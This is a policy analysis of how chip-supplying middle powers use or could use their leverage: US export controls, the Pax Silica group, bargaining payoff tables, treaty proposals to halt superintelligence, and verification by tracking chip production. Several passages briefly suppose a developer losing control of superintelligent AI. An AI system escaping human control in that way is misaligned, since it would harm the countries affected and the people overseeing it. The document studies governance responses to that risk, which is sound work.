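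Chip tools are much harder to build without American technology. Under the 25 percent de minimis rule, a toolmaker with 30 percent American content could avoid US export controls by replacing a sixth of that content. The zero threshold of December 2024 gives foreign firms more reason to stop using American technology, but they avoid the controls only if they replace all of it. For now, only China is trying to build a whole supply chain without American technology.

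American dependence on allies' machines, materials and memory limits Washington more immediately, and Brookings treats the mutual dependence between the United States and its allies as a reason for restraint on all sides. Washington can still block a supplier's sales to China, but its dependence rules out most measures that would shut the supplier down. That dependence is also one reason Washington kept the Korean memory plants in China supplied after 2022.

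American companies can restrain Washington more than foreign governments can. The June order also cut off Anthropic's American customers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the heads of Nvidia and Adobe were among those who asked the administration to restore access. Their influence on the decision is hard to judge because Anthropic was fixing the safeguard at the same time. Nvidia also lobbied for permission to sell to China, and the president listened to its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

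The United States therefore does not always prevail. China made it retreat on the ownership rule with a threat that China could carry out and whose effects American factories had already felt. No supplier state has publicly tried anything similar. Allies have obtained delays and exemptions, mostly when American companies or buyers also stood to gain, but they have sometimes failed even then. SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, tied a large investment in the United States to licences for Dalian, and the licences were still pending when Solidigm dropped the project.

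## Alignment, hedging and the Pax Silica group

Supplier states have mostly faced American pressure one at a time, and each has obtained a delay or an exemption that Washington could later withdraw. A government in that position can move closer to one great power, keep ties with both, or work with others that have the same problem. Since December 2025 the United States has also offered membership in Pax Silica, a group that coordinates its members' chip and AI supply chains. Most of the states covered here have joined.

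### What the members signed

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in Washington. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

| Date | Main signatories |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel, United Kingdom |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| February to May 2026 | India, Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway |
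| 23 June 2026 | EU, Netherlands, Germany, Greece |
| Later in June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and a few others |
| 31 July 2026 | Italy |

Taiwan is not a signatory but endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have not signed.

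Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) includes the full text of the short declaration. Its verbs are mostly "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". The signatories want to work together on everything from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models, and to protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity, a complaint usually aimed at China, which the text does not name. The declaration sets up no secretariat, budget, voting procedure or penalty.

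Two passages come closest to commitments. The members "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each government keeps its own export policy. They also "will endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology.

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how little that second passage guarantees. It cut off users in Japan, South Korea and Britain, which had been members of Pax Silica for six months. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands signed eleven days after the suspension began and a week before it ended.

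Members have since added more documents of the same kind. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). On 15 November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. The signatories plan five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and technology security, but the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

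American funding is just as uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. A second project, worth up to $50 million, would start in Panama and use cryptographic records and AI risk scores to decide which cargo customs officers should inspect. If it worked, it could help hubs such as Singapore and Dubai catch diverted servers, but the department had not publicly named a contractor by mid-November.

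According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, members receive "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but their companies appear unable to join the consortia that sell AI packages under the related American export programme. If so, members take part mainly as customers. Beijing still objects to the group. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

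### Why France first opposed EU entry

On 27 March 2026, EU ambassadors failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate entry into Pax Silica, because France would have voted against it. Paulic, in *Semiconductors*, reports French fears that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests, with governance centred on the United States. France denied that it was alone, saying seven other members also wanted clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026).

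Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, reports that France portrayed the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe and as contrary to the EU's effort to rely less on foreign technology. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, gives some grounds for the second complaint. He contrasts "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" that some international forums promote, and he thinks the latter risks "synchronized mediocrity".

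Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join so that it could present a united front to Washington. EU unity was already weakening, since Sweden had signed alone ten days before the March meeting and Finland followed in April. Some governments feared that the United States would try to divide the member states, and each separate signature made it harder for the others to stay out.

The Commission won the doubters over with assurances. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, it told member states that the declaration was not legally binding and would not affect EU rules on export controls or foreign investment screening. The Commission also promised to consult them before Pax Silica meetings, and Washington promised that the group would not replace the G7's work. EU ambassadors approved entry on 3 June.

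The assurances mostly confirmed what the declaration's loose wording already implied, so France gained a say in how the Commission behaves inside the group but little change to the group itself. Eastern members in particular also wanted guarantees of chip supply, probably because the AI Diffusion Rule had capped chip exports to Poland and several of its neighbours while exempting Germany and the Netherlands. The Commission said it would ask Washington to confirm a promise of access to chips from an August 2025 trade statement.

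### The Dutch signature of June 2026

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in Washington on 23 June, on a trip he had made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, the bill that could override Dutch decisions on ASML's sales to China. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch had attended the launch in December but waited so they could join alongside their European partners. The cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable security partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

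The two governments had other disputes that month. In late May the Dutch had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the login system for Dutch public services, because they feared the United States could use its laws to access the data. Days before the signing, ASML denied an American accusation, made without public evidence, that one of its most advanced machines had reached China.

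Pax Silica membership did not oblige the Dutch to match American controls, which they have kept resisting. Nor did it restrain Congress, which returned to the bill in the autumn and by December was close to attaching it to the defence budget. Dutch goodwill might have contributed to the negotiators' concession on servicing, but months of lobbying by several governments and companies could explain it equally well. The Netherlands, Germany and the EU were absent from the San Francisco signing in November. The State Department called that meeting a founders' retreat, but that does not explain their absence, because three later members signed there.

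Signing may still be worthwhile. It has few drawbacks, gives Dutch officials regular meetings with the Americans who handle supply chains, and spares the Dutch government from explaining why it stayed out. US officials can also now quote a written Dutch statement that cooperation on enforcement is important.

### Four strategies and their costs

Chatham House identifies four strategies for middle powers, which it calls specialize, align, share and hedge. Its example of sharing is the EU as a whole, so the table uses one member, Germany.

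| Strategy | Example | What the state gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize: become indispensable in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands | Influence through ASML | Heavy investment in one technology, which others will try to replace or buy |
| Align: commit to one superpower | UAE | Early access to American chips and models | Washington can change the terms |
| Share: pool money and rules with other states | Germany, through the EU | Size that no member has alone | Slow decisions and uneven commitment |
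| Hedge: combine suppliers from several countries | Singapore | Freedom to switch | Expensive to run, and suspicion from every side |

Specialist countries also have to keep control of what they build. Chatham House counts Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss, though at the time people saw it as a compliment to British research. It recommends that governments take powers to block such purchases and trade their speciality for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute.

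The UAE has benefited from alignment but is exposed to changes in US rules. Chatham House presents it as a valued partner that used its money and energy to get good terms. Those terms have since become less favourable, because Abu Dhabi's G42 will lose its licence exemption in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company. Chatham House advises states that align to put the conditions for suspending an arrangement in writing, and the UAE would benefit from that protection. But the United States writes its export rules alone and is unlikely to give up the right to change them.

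According to Chatham House, sharing works best when the members face the same threat, trust each other and can enforce discipline. The dispute over joining Pax Silica suggests that the EU has trouble enforcing discipline. Smaller groups, such as the Nordic countries building data centres together, might agree more easily but would have less to bargain with.

Singapore is a better example of hedging than Japan, although Chatham House names both. It includes Japan because Tokyo combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese telecoms companies and language models. But Chatham House also limits the strategy to states without a security threat serious enough to push them towards alignment, and Japan's dispute with China is pushing it towards Washington. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and also belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the rival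 body that China promotes. The November rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore suggests that hedging can make such chips harder to get, although BIS's stated reason was diversion.

In practice, states mix these strategies. The Netherlands specializes in lithography, shares trade policy with the EU and has aligned with Washington on EUV machines since 2019.

### Join the American supply chain, or build a coalition?

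Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, argues that they should join the US-led supply chain. He reasons that American models are ahead of everyone else's and that no middle power is likely to build an equivalent soon. If frontier AI becomes essential to an economy, a state without reliable access falls behind. A state that supplies something American companies need can ask for access in return. The earlier it joins, the more American factories and data centres will come to depend on it.

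Brookings and researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy put more weight on middle powers working with each other. Such a coalition could buy compute jointly or build its own models, much as European governments combined to create Airbus when none of them could compete with Boeing alone. Members would then have an alternative if Washington cut off access again. Some advocates would also use a coalition to press for limits on the most powerful AI.

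The two sides disagree mainly about what Washington will do. Joining benefits a country if the United States shows restraint when members' needs are at stake, but its record so far is poor. The June suspension made no exception for members. When China imposed trade measures on Japan, a founding member, the United States gave less help than Tokyo expected.

The case for a coalition has a practical weakness, because a joint project would still run on Nvidia processors. Members would have to stay on good terms with the United States for years while trying to depend on it less. They could start with projects Washington has little reason to punish, such as shared stocks of Chinese rare earths or smaller models for hospitals and ministries. These would protect members from some kinds of pressure but give them little influence over frontier AI.

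A state can join Pax Silica and a middle-power coalition at the same time, and several EU members are in effect doing so. A state has to choose between them only when Washington asks for something the coalition has agreed to refuse.

### Why holding out together is hard

Suppose Washington asks the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing chipmaking tools in China. If both refuse, Washington settles for milder controls. If only one refuses, it faces retaliation alone, while the other gets a reward, such as lower tariffs. If both agree, neither has anything special to offer, so both accept strict terms. The numbers are invented, and each pair lists the Dutch result first.

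| | Japan holds out | Japan makes a deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands holds out** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Netherlands makes a deal** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Dutch expect Japan to hold out, making a deal gives them a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If they expect Japan to make a deal, making one too gives them 1 instead of 0. They do better with a deal either way, and so does Japan, so both make a deal and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held out. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

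Something like it happened with the zero de minimis threshold of December 2024, which spared Dutch and Japanese toolmakers but not South Korean ones.

The table assumes that Washington gives way when both countries refuse, which is doubtful. Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule to both and block the servicing under American law. If that left each with less than 1, they would do better to accept the strict terms, even if they trusted each other completely. Refusing together helps only suppliers that can also hurt Washington by holding out. The Netherlands and Japan could do so by withholding EUV machines and photoresist from American companies and their foundries, but neither has publicly threatened to.

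### What could change the payoffs

Repetition helps. Suppose the two governments face this choice every year, and that a betrayed partner never cooperates again. A separate deal gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If a government values each year at a fraction *w* of the year before, the later losses are worth:

2*w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

This is more than 1 whenever *w* is above one-third. Most governments give next year more weight than that, so in theory they should hold out. But the MATCH Act would press allies to decide once, within months, which makes the choice look more like a single round. A minister who expects to lose the next election may also give the future little weight.

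Shared compensation could work even in a single round. Suppose each government first pays 2 into a common fund. A government that makes a separate deal forfeits its deposit to the partner that held out; otherwise, both get their deposits back.

| | Japan holds out | Japan makes a deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands holds out** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Netherlands makes a deal** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Holding out is now better whatever the other does, and any deposit above 1 has this effect. But Washington can respond by offering a better separate deal. If that deal were worth 6, the deposit would have to exceed 3. The chip suppliers have no such fund, and a parliament would find it hard to explain why it had paid a foreign treasury for the right to make its own trade deal.

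The EU has a stronger tool in its anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The Commission investigates, and the member states decide by qualified majority whether there has been coercion, so no single government has a veto. If talks fail, the Commission can impose tariffs or restrict investment and access to public contracts and services markets. This would raise the 0 that a lone holdout gets in the first payoff table, because Washington would have to expect retaliation from the whole EU.

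The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument could take too long to help. The investigation can last four months and the member states' decision another two, while the Senate's MATCH Act would give allies only 150 days to align. Washington would also argue that an export control is a security measure. The cost of a trade war would fall partly on members with no stake in lithography. Germany backed the Dutch against the bill in November, but its carmakers sell heavily in the United States, so it may be less willing to risk a tariff war. The instrument does not cover Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

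The closest test of the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument came in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, over Greenland. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument, and Trump dropped the threat within days. The prospect of retaliation may have influenced his decision, but so may falling share prices and talks at NATO.

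The Commission was already preparing the instrument when China blocked Lithuanian goods in late 2021. It may suit disputes with Beijing better than those with Washington, since no EU member relies on China for its defence. Even with Beijing, the EU has been cautious, and it did not use the instrument in the Nexperia dispute of October 2025.

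## Using chip supply to press for limits on AI development

When supplier states have worked together, they have mostly tried to protect their own trade. Some AI safety researchers want them to use their position in the chip supply chain to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They reason that middle powers can't win a race to ASI and could lose heavily no matter who does. If the winner loses control of its systems, the harm will spread to other countries, and if it keeps control, it may become powerful enough to ignore their sovereignty.

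### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, sets out the most ambitious plan of this kind. It calls the usual alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes for good treatment after the superpower has won. The middle power has little say over whether the superpower's AI is safe, so the wager could fail even if the superpower kept its word.

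Under the plan, middle powers would bring a treaty into force without the United States or China. Members would put comprehensive export controls on AI-related hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. Its proponents cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for such controls. A non-member could escape the restrictions by joining and accepting inspections. For these inspections, the plan relies on separate schemes, such as a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

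If a country pursued dangerous AI research outside the treaty, the members would raise the penalty each time it crossed an agreed red line:

1. stricter export controls
2. sanctions on particular targets
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

All members would act at the same time. Outsiders would know in advance how each step would harm them, and a superpower would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group. The proponents also expect membership to become more attractive as the group grows. Eventually each superpower might fear that its rival would join first and leave it facing everyone else alone.

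In extreme cases the treaty would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence. Proponents argue that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, whereas the first country to automate AI research could keep extending its lead until nobody could resist it. The legal claim is weak. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first even at an army massing on its border, which is much closer to an attack than training a model is. The members could agree on a broader reading, but it would not bind the United States or China, and both have a veto in the UN Security Council.

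### The 20 percent thresholds

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, members would have no obligations and little reason to fear retaliation, so a government would have little to lose by signing early.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world GDP at about $128 trillion, which makes the first threshold $25.6 trillion. *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, puts world population at about 8.3 billion, which makes the second 1.66 billion. The table applies both thresholds to five likely members, using rounded national population estimates.

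| Member | GDP, trillions of dollars | Share of world GDP | Population, millions | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 22.8 | 17.8% | 450 | 5.4% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3.4% | 123 | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | 3.3% | 70 | 0.8% |
| Canada | 2.5 | 1.9% | 41 | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 2.2 | 1.8% | 52 | 0.6% |
| **All five** | **36.2** | **28.2%** | **736** | **8.9%** |
| **Threshold** | **25.6** | **20%** | **1,660** | **20%** |

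No member reaches either threshold alone. The EU and Japan together would pass the GDP test. The five would still pass it, with about 22 percent, if the treaty measured GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries. (The IMF puts world output on that measure at about $223 trillion.)

The five have less than half the population they need, a shortfall of about 920 million people. Adding every other advanced economy except the United States would barely help, because all advanced economies outside the United States hold only 9.6 percent of the world's people, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). India, with 1.48 billion people, could close the gap alone and would bring the total to about 27 percent of the world's population. Without India or China, it would take at least four more large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria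 and Brazil, which together have about a billion people.

India would therefore have a strong bargaining position. If the other large developing countries stayed out, its signature would decide whether the treaty took effect, although it makes none of the machines, memory or advanced processors that the treaty's threats depend on. India has joined Pax Silica and needs American chips for its own AI plans, so it might demand a lot in return for signing.

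Neither threshold counts chips or tools. The next table compares a group chosen for its place in the chip supply chain with a group chosen for its size.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Treaty in force? | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | 11.3% | 3.6% | No | EUV machines, their optics, photoresist, advanced fabrication, most HBM |
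| India, United Kingdom, France, Italy, Brazil, Canada, Mexico, Australia, Spain | 20.4% | about 26% | Yes | None of these |

The first group could stop nearly all production of advanced AI processors, but its treaty would never take effect. The second group's treaty would take effect at once, but its export controls would hardly slow an American or Chinese developer. The second group could also restrict access to its large market for AI services, though American companies would keep their home customers. This example ignores EU law, which would make it hard for France, Italy and Spain to adopt a separate trade policy.

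A third condition could fix this by requiring the members to control any two of several chokepoints. South Korea's memory and the Netherlands' lithography machines might be enough, for example, without Taiwan, whose status would complicate any treaty. Naming the states that must join would be riskier because it would give each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force.

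### Access first, guarantees later

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a plan with a different first aim. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, though China might. It proposes that middle powers start by helping the United States stay ahead of China and insisting on a reward, rather than by trying to prevent superintelligence.

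In the first stage, middle powers would demand access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought thinks this might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. To make access harder to withdraw, governments could host data centres in return for guarantees, buy stakes in AI companies, support American foreign policy, and spread AI through their economies so that cutting them off would cost the companies more.

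The allies would also need an alternative to the United States, and Forethought thinks China is the only one. Ultimately they would have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which Forethought admits is far outside mainstream politics. It also suggests that allies might eventually need a way to disable American data centres if Washington broke the bargain, and that those with nuclear weapons should keep them.

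The second stage is a fallback in case the United States becomes dominant anyway. Middle powers would first ask for a pause in AI development. If Washington refused, they would demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In Forethought's optimistic case, Washington would give up little, since it could still become as rich as it liked. In the pessimistic case, an irreversible promise would require the United States to permanently hand over some military and political power to an AI. Inspectors would also struggle to verify the promise, because they would have to judge whether people with other AI systems could ever overpower the protected one. Forethought therefore wants middle powers to start early with smaller demands, such as publication of the rules that govern AI systems in the US government.

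The threat to supply China is weakest for the states with the most to withhold. Taiwan would be arming the government that claims its territory, Japan and South Korea would risk losing American troops, and ASML its American light sources. Carrying out the threat would also speed up China's AI programme, which would work against a state that wants a pause. Hosting data centres and buying shares are more realistic options, though the June suspension of Anthropic's newest models shows that a company's guarantee offers little protection if its government can override it.

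The two plans also rely on the same leverage. A government that supplies lithography machines in exchange for guaranteed access to American models would lose that access if it later withheld the machines to enforce a halt in AI development.

### Would a cut-off slow frontier AI?

A halt in chip deliveries leaves existing data centres running, so how long it delays AI development depends on how fast developers learn to do more with the chips they have. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

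Suppose new chips would otherwise triple a developer's compute every year. The table shows how long the developer would take to reach 81 times its present effective compute. Effective compute is the developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods it runs.

| Yearly gain from better methods | With new chips | Without new chips | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
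| 60 times | 10 months | 13 months | About 3 months |

A two-year delay would be substantial, but a three-month delay would hardly justify a trade war. The real delay is probably longer than the table suggests at either rate, because researchers need chips to test new methods. But a handful of processors can run a copy of a model that took tens of thousands to train, and Barnett also warns that AI systems able to automate research could drive rapid progress on chips that developers already own.

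A cut-off would also hurt the US more than China. US and allied controls already keep EUV machines, HBM and TSMC's best processes from China, so an embargo on all three would mostly hurt American companies, and Washington would reasonably see it as help for Beijing. To put comparable pressure on China, the coalition would also have to stop photoresist sales and equipment repairs, because Chinese factories still depend on both. Beijing could respond by restricting rare-earth exports.

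A delay might still matter if it changed a superpower's decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states that choose between racing and pausing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe taken from expert surveys. In one version, both states would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other would exploit its pause. Some invented payoffs show what a cut-off could do in that situation: a joint pause counts as 0, winning as 100, losing as −60 and a catastrophe as −400. Any race carries the 15 percent risk, and if both states race, they are equally likely to win.

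| A superpower's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −111 |
| Race | 25 | −43 |
| Race, under a cut-off that costs it 30 | −5 | −73 |

If suppliers don't cut off chips, each superpower does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A cut-off that lowers a racer's payoff by 30 makes pausing the better response to a rival that pauses, but racing is still the better response to a rival that races. For pausing to be better in both cases, the cut-off would have to lower the payoff by more than 68. On these numbers, suppliers could maintain a pause much more easily than they could start one. They would also have to cut off whichever side broke the pause, and each superpower would need a reliable way to know that the other had stopped.

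### Would the members hold together?

In January 2026, Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* criticised the Conjecture and ControlAI plan as an all-in strategy with no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects. Instead of confronting the whole coalition, Washington could offer Japan lower tariffs, South Korea licences for its plants in China and the Netherlands an exemption from the MATCH Act, and reward whichever government left first, much as in the payoff table for the Dutch and Japanese.

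Defenders of the plan answer that the treaty could punish members that leave, and that superficial motives would break under such pressure anyway. They argue that the group would be held together by leaders' shared belief that even the best outcome of a race would leave their states under American or Chinese control. A leader who believed that, they say, would not leave in exchange for a tariff cut. But a treaty that relied on leaders' beliefs would have to survive elections in more than thirty countries, counting the EU's members separately, and it is hard to penalize a former member that has American support.

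The treaty's ban on AI services from outsiders might damage unity more than American threats. The strongest models come from the United States and China, so members would lose access to them for years. Europeans complained in June about losing such access for 18 days. Chatham House finds that anxiety over access to frontier technology has already made middle powers less interested in strict governance. Companies in member states would also have to compete with foreign rivals that used better models, and they would lobby their governments to leave.

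MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this problem by offering members access to the coalition's computing clusters and helping poorer countries with monitoring costs. It can offer this because it expects the United States and China to be founding members and puts them in charge of the coalition. A group of middle powers would have far less compute to share and no frontier models. It could offer members priority for Korean memory or Taiwanese processors, but that would matter mainly to members with data centres to equip.

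MIRI also points out that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a handful moving abroad could make a large difference to a programme there. This is less of a problem for a coalition without the superpowers, because most of those researchers already work outside the coalition.

### Would it come in time?

Even with the support of the leading powers, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about twenty months to come into force after it opened for signature in 1968, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years after it opened in 1993. A middle-power treaty would need years of diplomacy before it could impose its first export control, and only its controls on memory and photoresist would have an effect within months.

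The plan's proponents accept that timing is critical. If American or Chinese leaders believed that ASI was only a few years away, they might tolerate enormous temporary losses for a chance at lasting dominance, and even complete economic isolation might not stop them. Leicht discussed why the middle powers may have only a few years to act in an interview with the podcaster Danny Buerkli. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* suggests that the world may already be unable to stop AI's advance, though it can still govern how people use AI.

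Nobody can say with confidence when it would be too late to act. Barnett thinks governments may pass a point of no return without noticing, and recommends modest steps now to keep the option of restraint open. That is a sound argument for preparing a coalition early, but political conditions suggest governments won't. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is progressing, and he expects some to notice only after they have fallen behind. He thinks a left-behind Europe might then restrict ASML's exports as a "desperation move", against its own economic interests. A cut-off is therefore most likely to come late, when it would do least to change a superpower's course.

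Starting early would also let the coalition use smaller threats, because Washington and Beijing have less to lose by accepting limits while ASI still seems distant.

### Would it provoke conflict?

A superpower that believed its national security depended on AI could treat a chip embargo as a hostile act. The claimed right of self-defence makes this worse, because it implies that the same coalition might later use force. Leicht describes the plan as a threat to sabotage critical digital infrastructure belonging to an "erstwhile ally". A government that took the threat seriously might move its most important AI work to secret or military sites, making later inspection harder.

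Taiwan would be in the most danger. If it joined an embargo, Washington might withhold arms just as Beijing gained a reason to test the island's defences. No penalty the coalition could impose on Beijing would make up for the loss of American protection.

Proponents reply that a race is dangerous too. A state that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance might attack its data centres whether or not a treaty existed, and published red lines would at least reduce the chance of miscalculation. That argument is reasonable for the economic penalties, which a coalition can raise gradually and reverse, but much weaker for force. MIRI notes that if states doubted they could stop a forbidden project, they might abandon restraint and join the race. Forethought, which favours stronger middle powers, also lists war and more extreme competition among the risks of a world with many powerful states.

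### Leicht's case against trying

Leicht also objects to the aim. He thinks other countries cannot dictate American AI policy, since any president would gain votes by refusing. He thinks the attempt would also discredit safety advocates. In Washington they would look like foreigners trying to bypass American voters, and at home like idealists using up national leverage on a global cause. He wants these advocates to help their own countries defend against misuse of AI, cope with lost jobs and adopt AI on good terms. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that the race middle powers can win is the one to bring frontier AI into their governments and economies.

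He writes that countries with strong positions in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but that using it would be "economically suicidal". That judgement fits a total halt in exports better than a limited one. Japanese photoresist makers and Korean memory makers would lose little at first. American retaliation would do more harm, but it would probably be milder if the halt were short and the demand modest.

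Proponents reject the charge of idealism, saying that a country's most basic national interest is to avoid human extinction or foreign domination. Leicht concedes that some advocates believe this but says nobody has had much success persuading governments of it. His objection is political, and an alarming accident could change the politics quickly. According to Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House expects serious global coordination on AI only after a cross-border crisis. Leicht also opposes the goal itself. In March 2026 he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" on his blog, *Threading the Needle*.

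Schwab and colleagues propose a more modest role. They agree that single middle powers can't write treaties that bind the frontier laboratories, but think these states can build the practical mechanisms around such treaties. The payoff example supports that division of labour. A supplier state that tried to force Washington and Beijing to stop would probably fail and suffer heavily for trying. If both had already agreed to stop, the same state could penalise either for starting again, and both would have some reason to want it to have that power.

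## Verifying an international AI agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, some of the evidence that each was complying could come from satellites and spies. Much of the rest is in factories, ports and data centres in other countries. The agreement would therefore need those countries to share production records, admit inspectors, track shipments and refuse to sell to anyone outside it.

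### The limits in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft is the most detailed text of this kind. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which California's law treats a model as frontier. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. A German company training a model of that size in Frankfurt would therefore need China's approval, unless the agreement's technical body had exempted the project, as it could for medical or self-driving systems.

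Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be located at a declared site. That limit is very low compared with BIS's November rule on rented compute, which starts at about 47 times as much computing power.

A council of the United States and China would run the agreement by consensus. It could invite other members to its discussions, and MIRI expects that states with particular leverage over AI development might later get seats.

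Supplier states would have good reason to insist on seats, because the draft would place heavy limits on their chip industries. It restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, which is a large part of what TSMC and SK hynix do. The council could also cap yearly chip production. Members would need the council's consent to sell chipmaking tools to one another, so the Dutch government could no longer approve an ASML sale without agreement from Washington and Beijing. In return, members could keep making, buying and using AI chips under supervision. The Dutch would probably consider that a bad deal unless they shared MIRI's belief that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

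### Counting chips as factories make them

New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors would follow each AI processor from fabrication through packaging, testing and server assembly until its owner installed it at a declared site. They would need Taiwan's cooperation to monitor processor production and packaging, and South Korea's to monitor memory production. The United States would also have to open Micron's plants and TSMC's Arizona plants to inspectors. Since Taiwan can't join UN bodies, MIRI suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections.

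Inspectors would not have to trust any single factory, because they could compare its records with those of its suppliers. Suppose that TSMC processes 10,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each, that 60 percent of the dies work, and that each finished processor carries eight stacks of memory. (All the numbers are invented.)

processors: 10,000 × 60 × 0.60 = 360,000

memory stacks: 360,000 × 8 = 2,880,000

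Suppose the factory falsely reports that only 58 percent of the dies work, and someone sends the unreported working dies to a secret buyer. That would hide 12,000 processors. If they were as fast as H100s, they could exceed the draft's training limit in about a day. But the processors also contain 96,000 memory stacks, which South Korean records would show going into the packaging line.

Scrap is the weak point in this check, because the missing stacks are only 3.3 percent of the total and a packager could plausibly claim to have spoiled that many. Inspectors would also have to see the spoiled parts. MIRI's draft deals with this by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. The comparison wouldn't cover processors that don't use high-bandwidth memory, such as Groq's chips, which keep their data in memory on the processor itself.

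Chinese production is harder to check from outside because SMIC can make the processors and CXMT is learning to make the memory. Korean and Taiwanese records would not show a discrepancy between the two. Under the draft, China would have to admit inspectors to these plants or stop making AI chips there.

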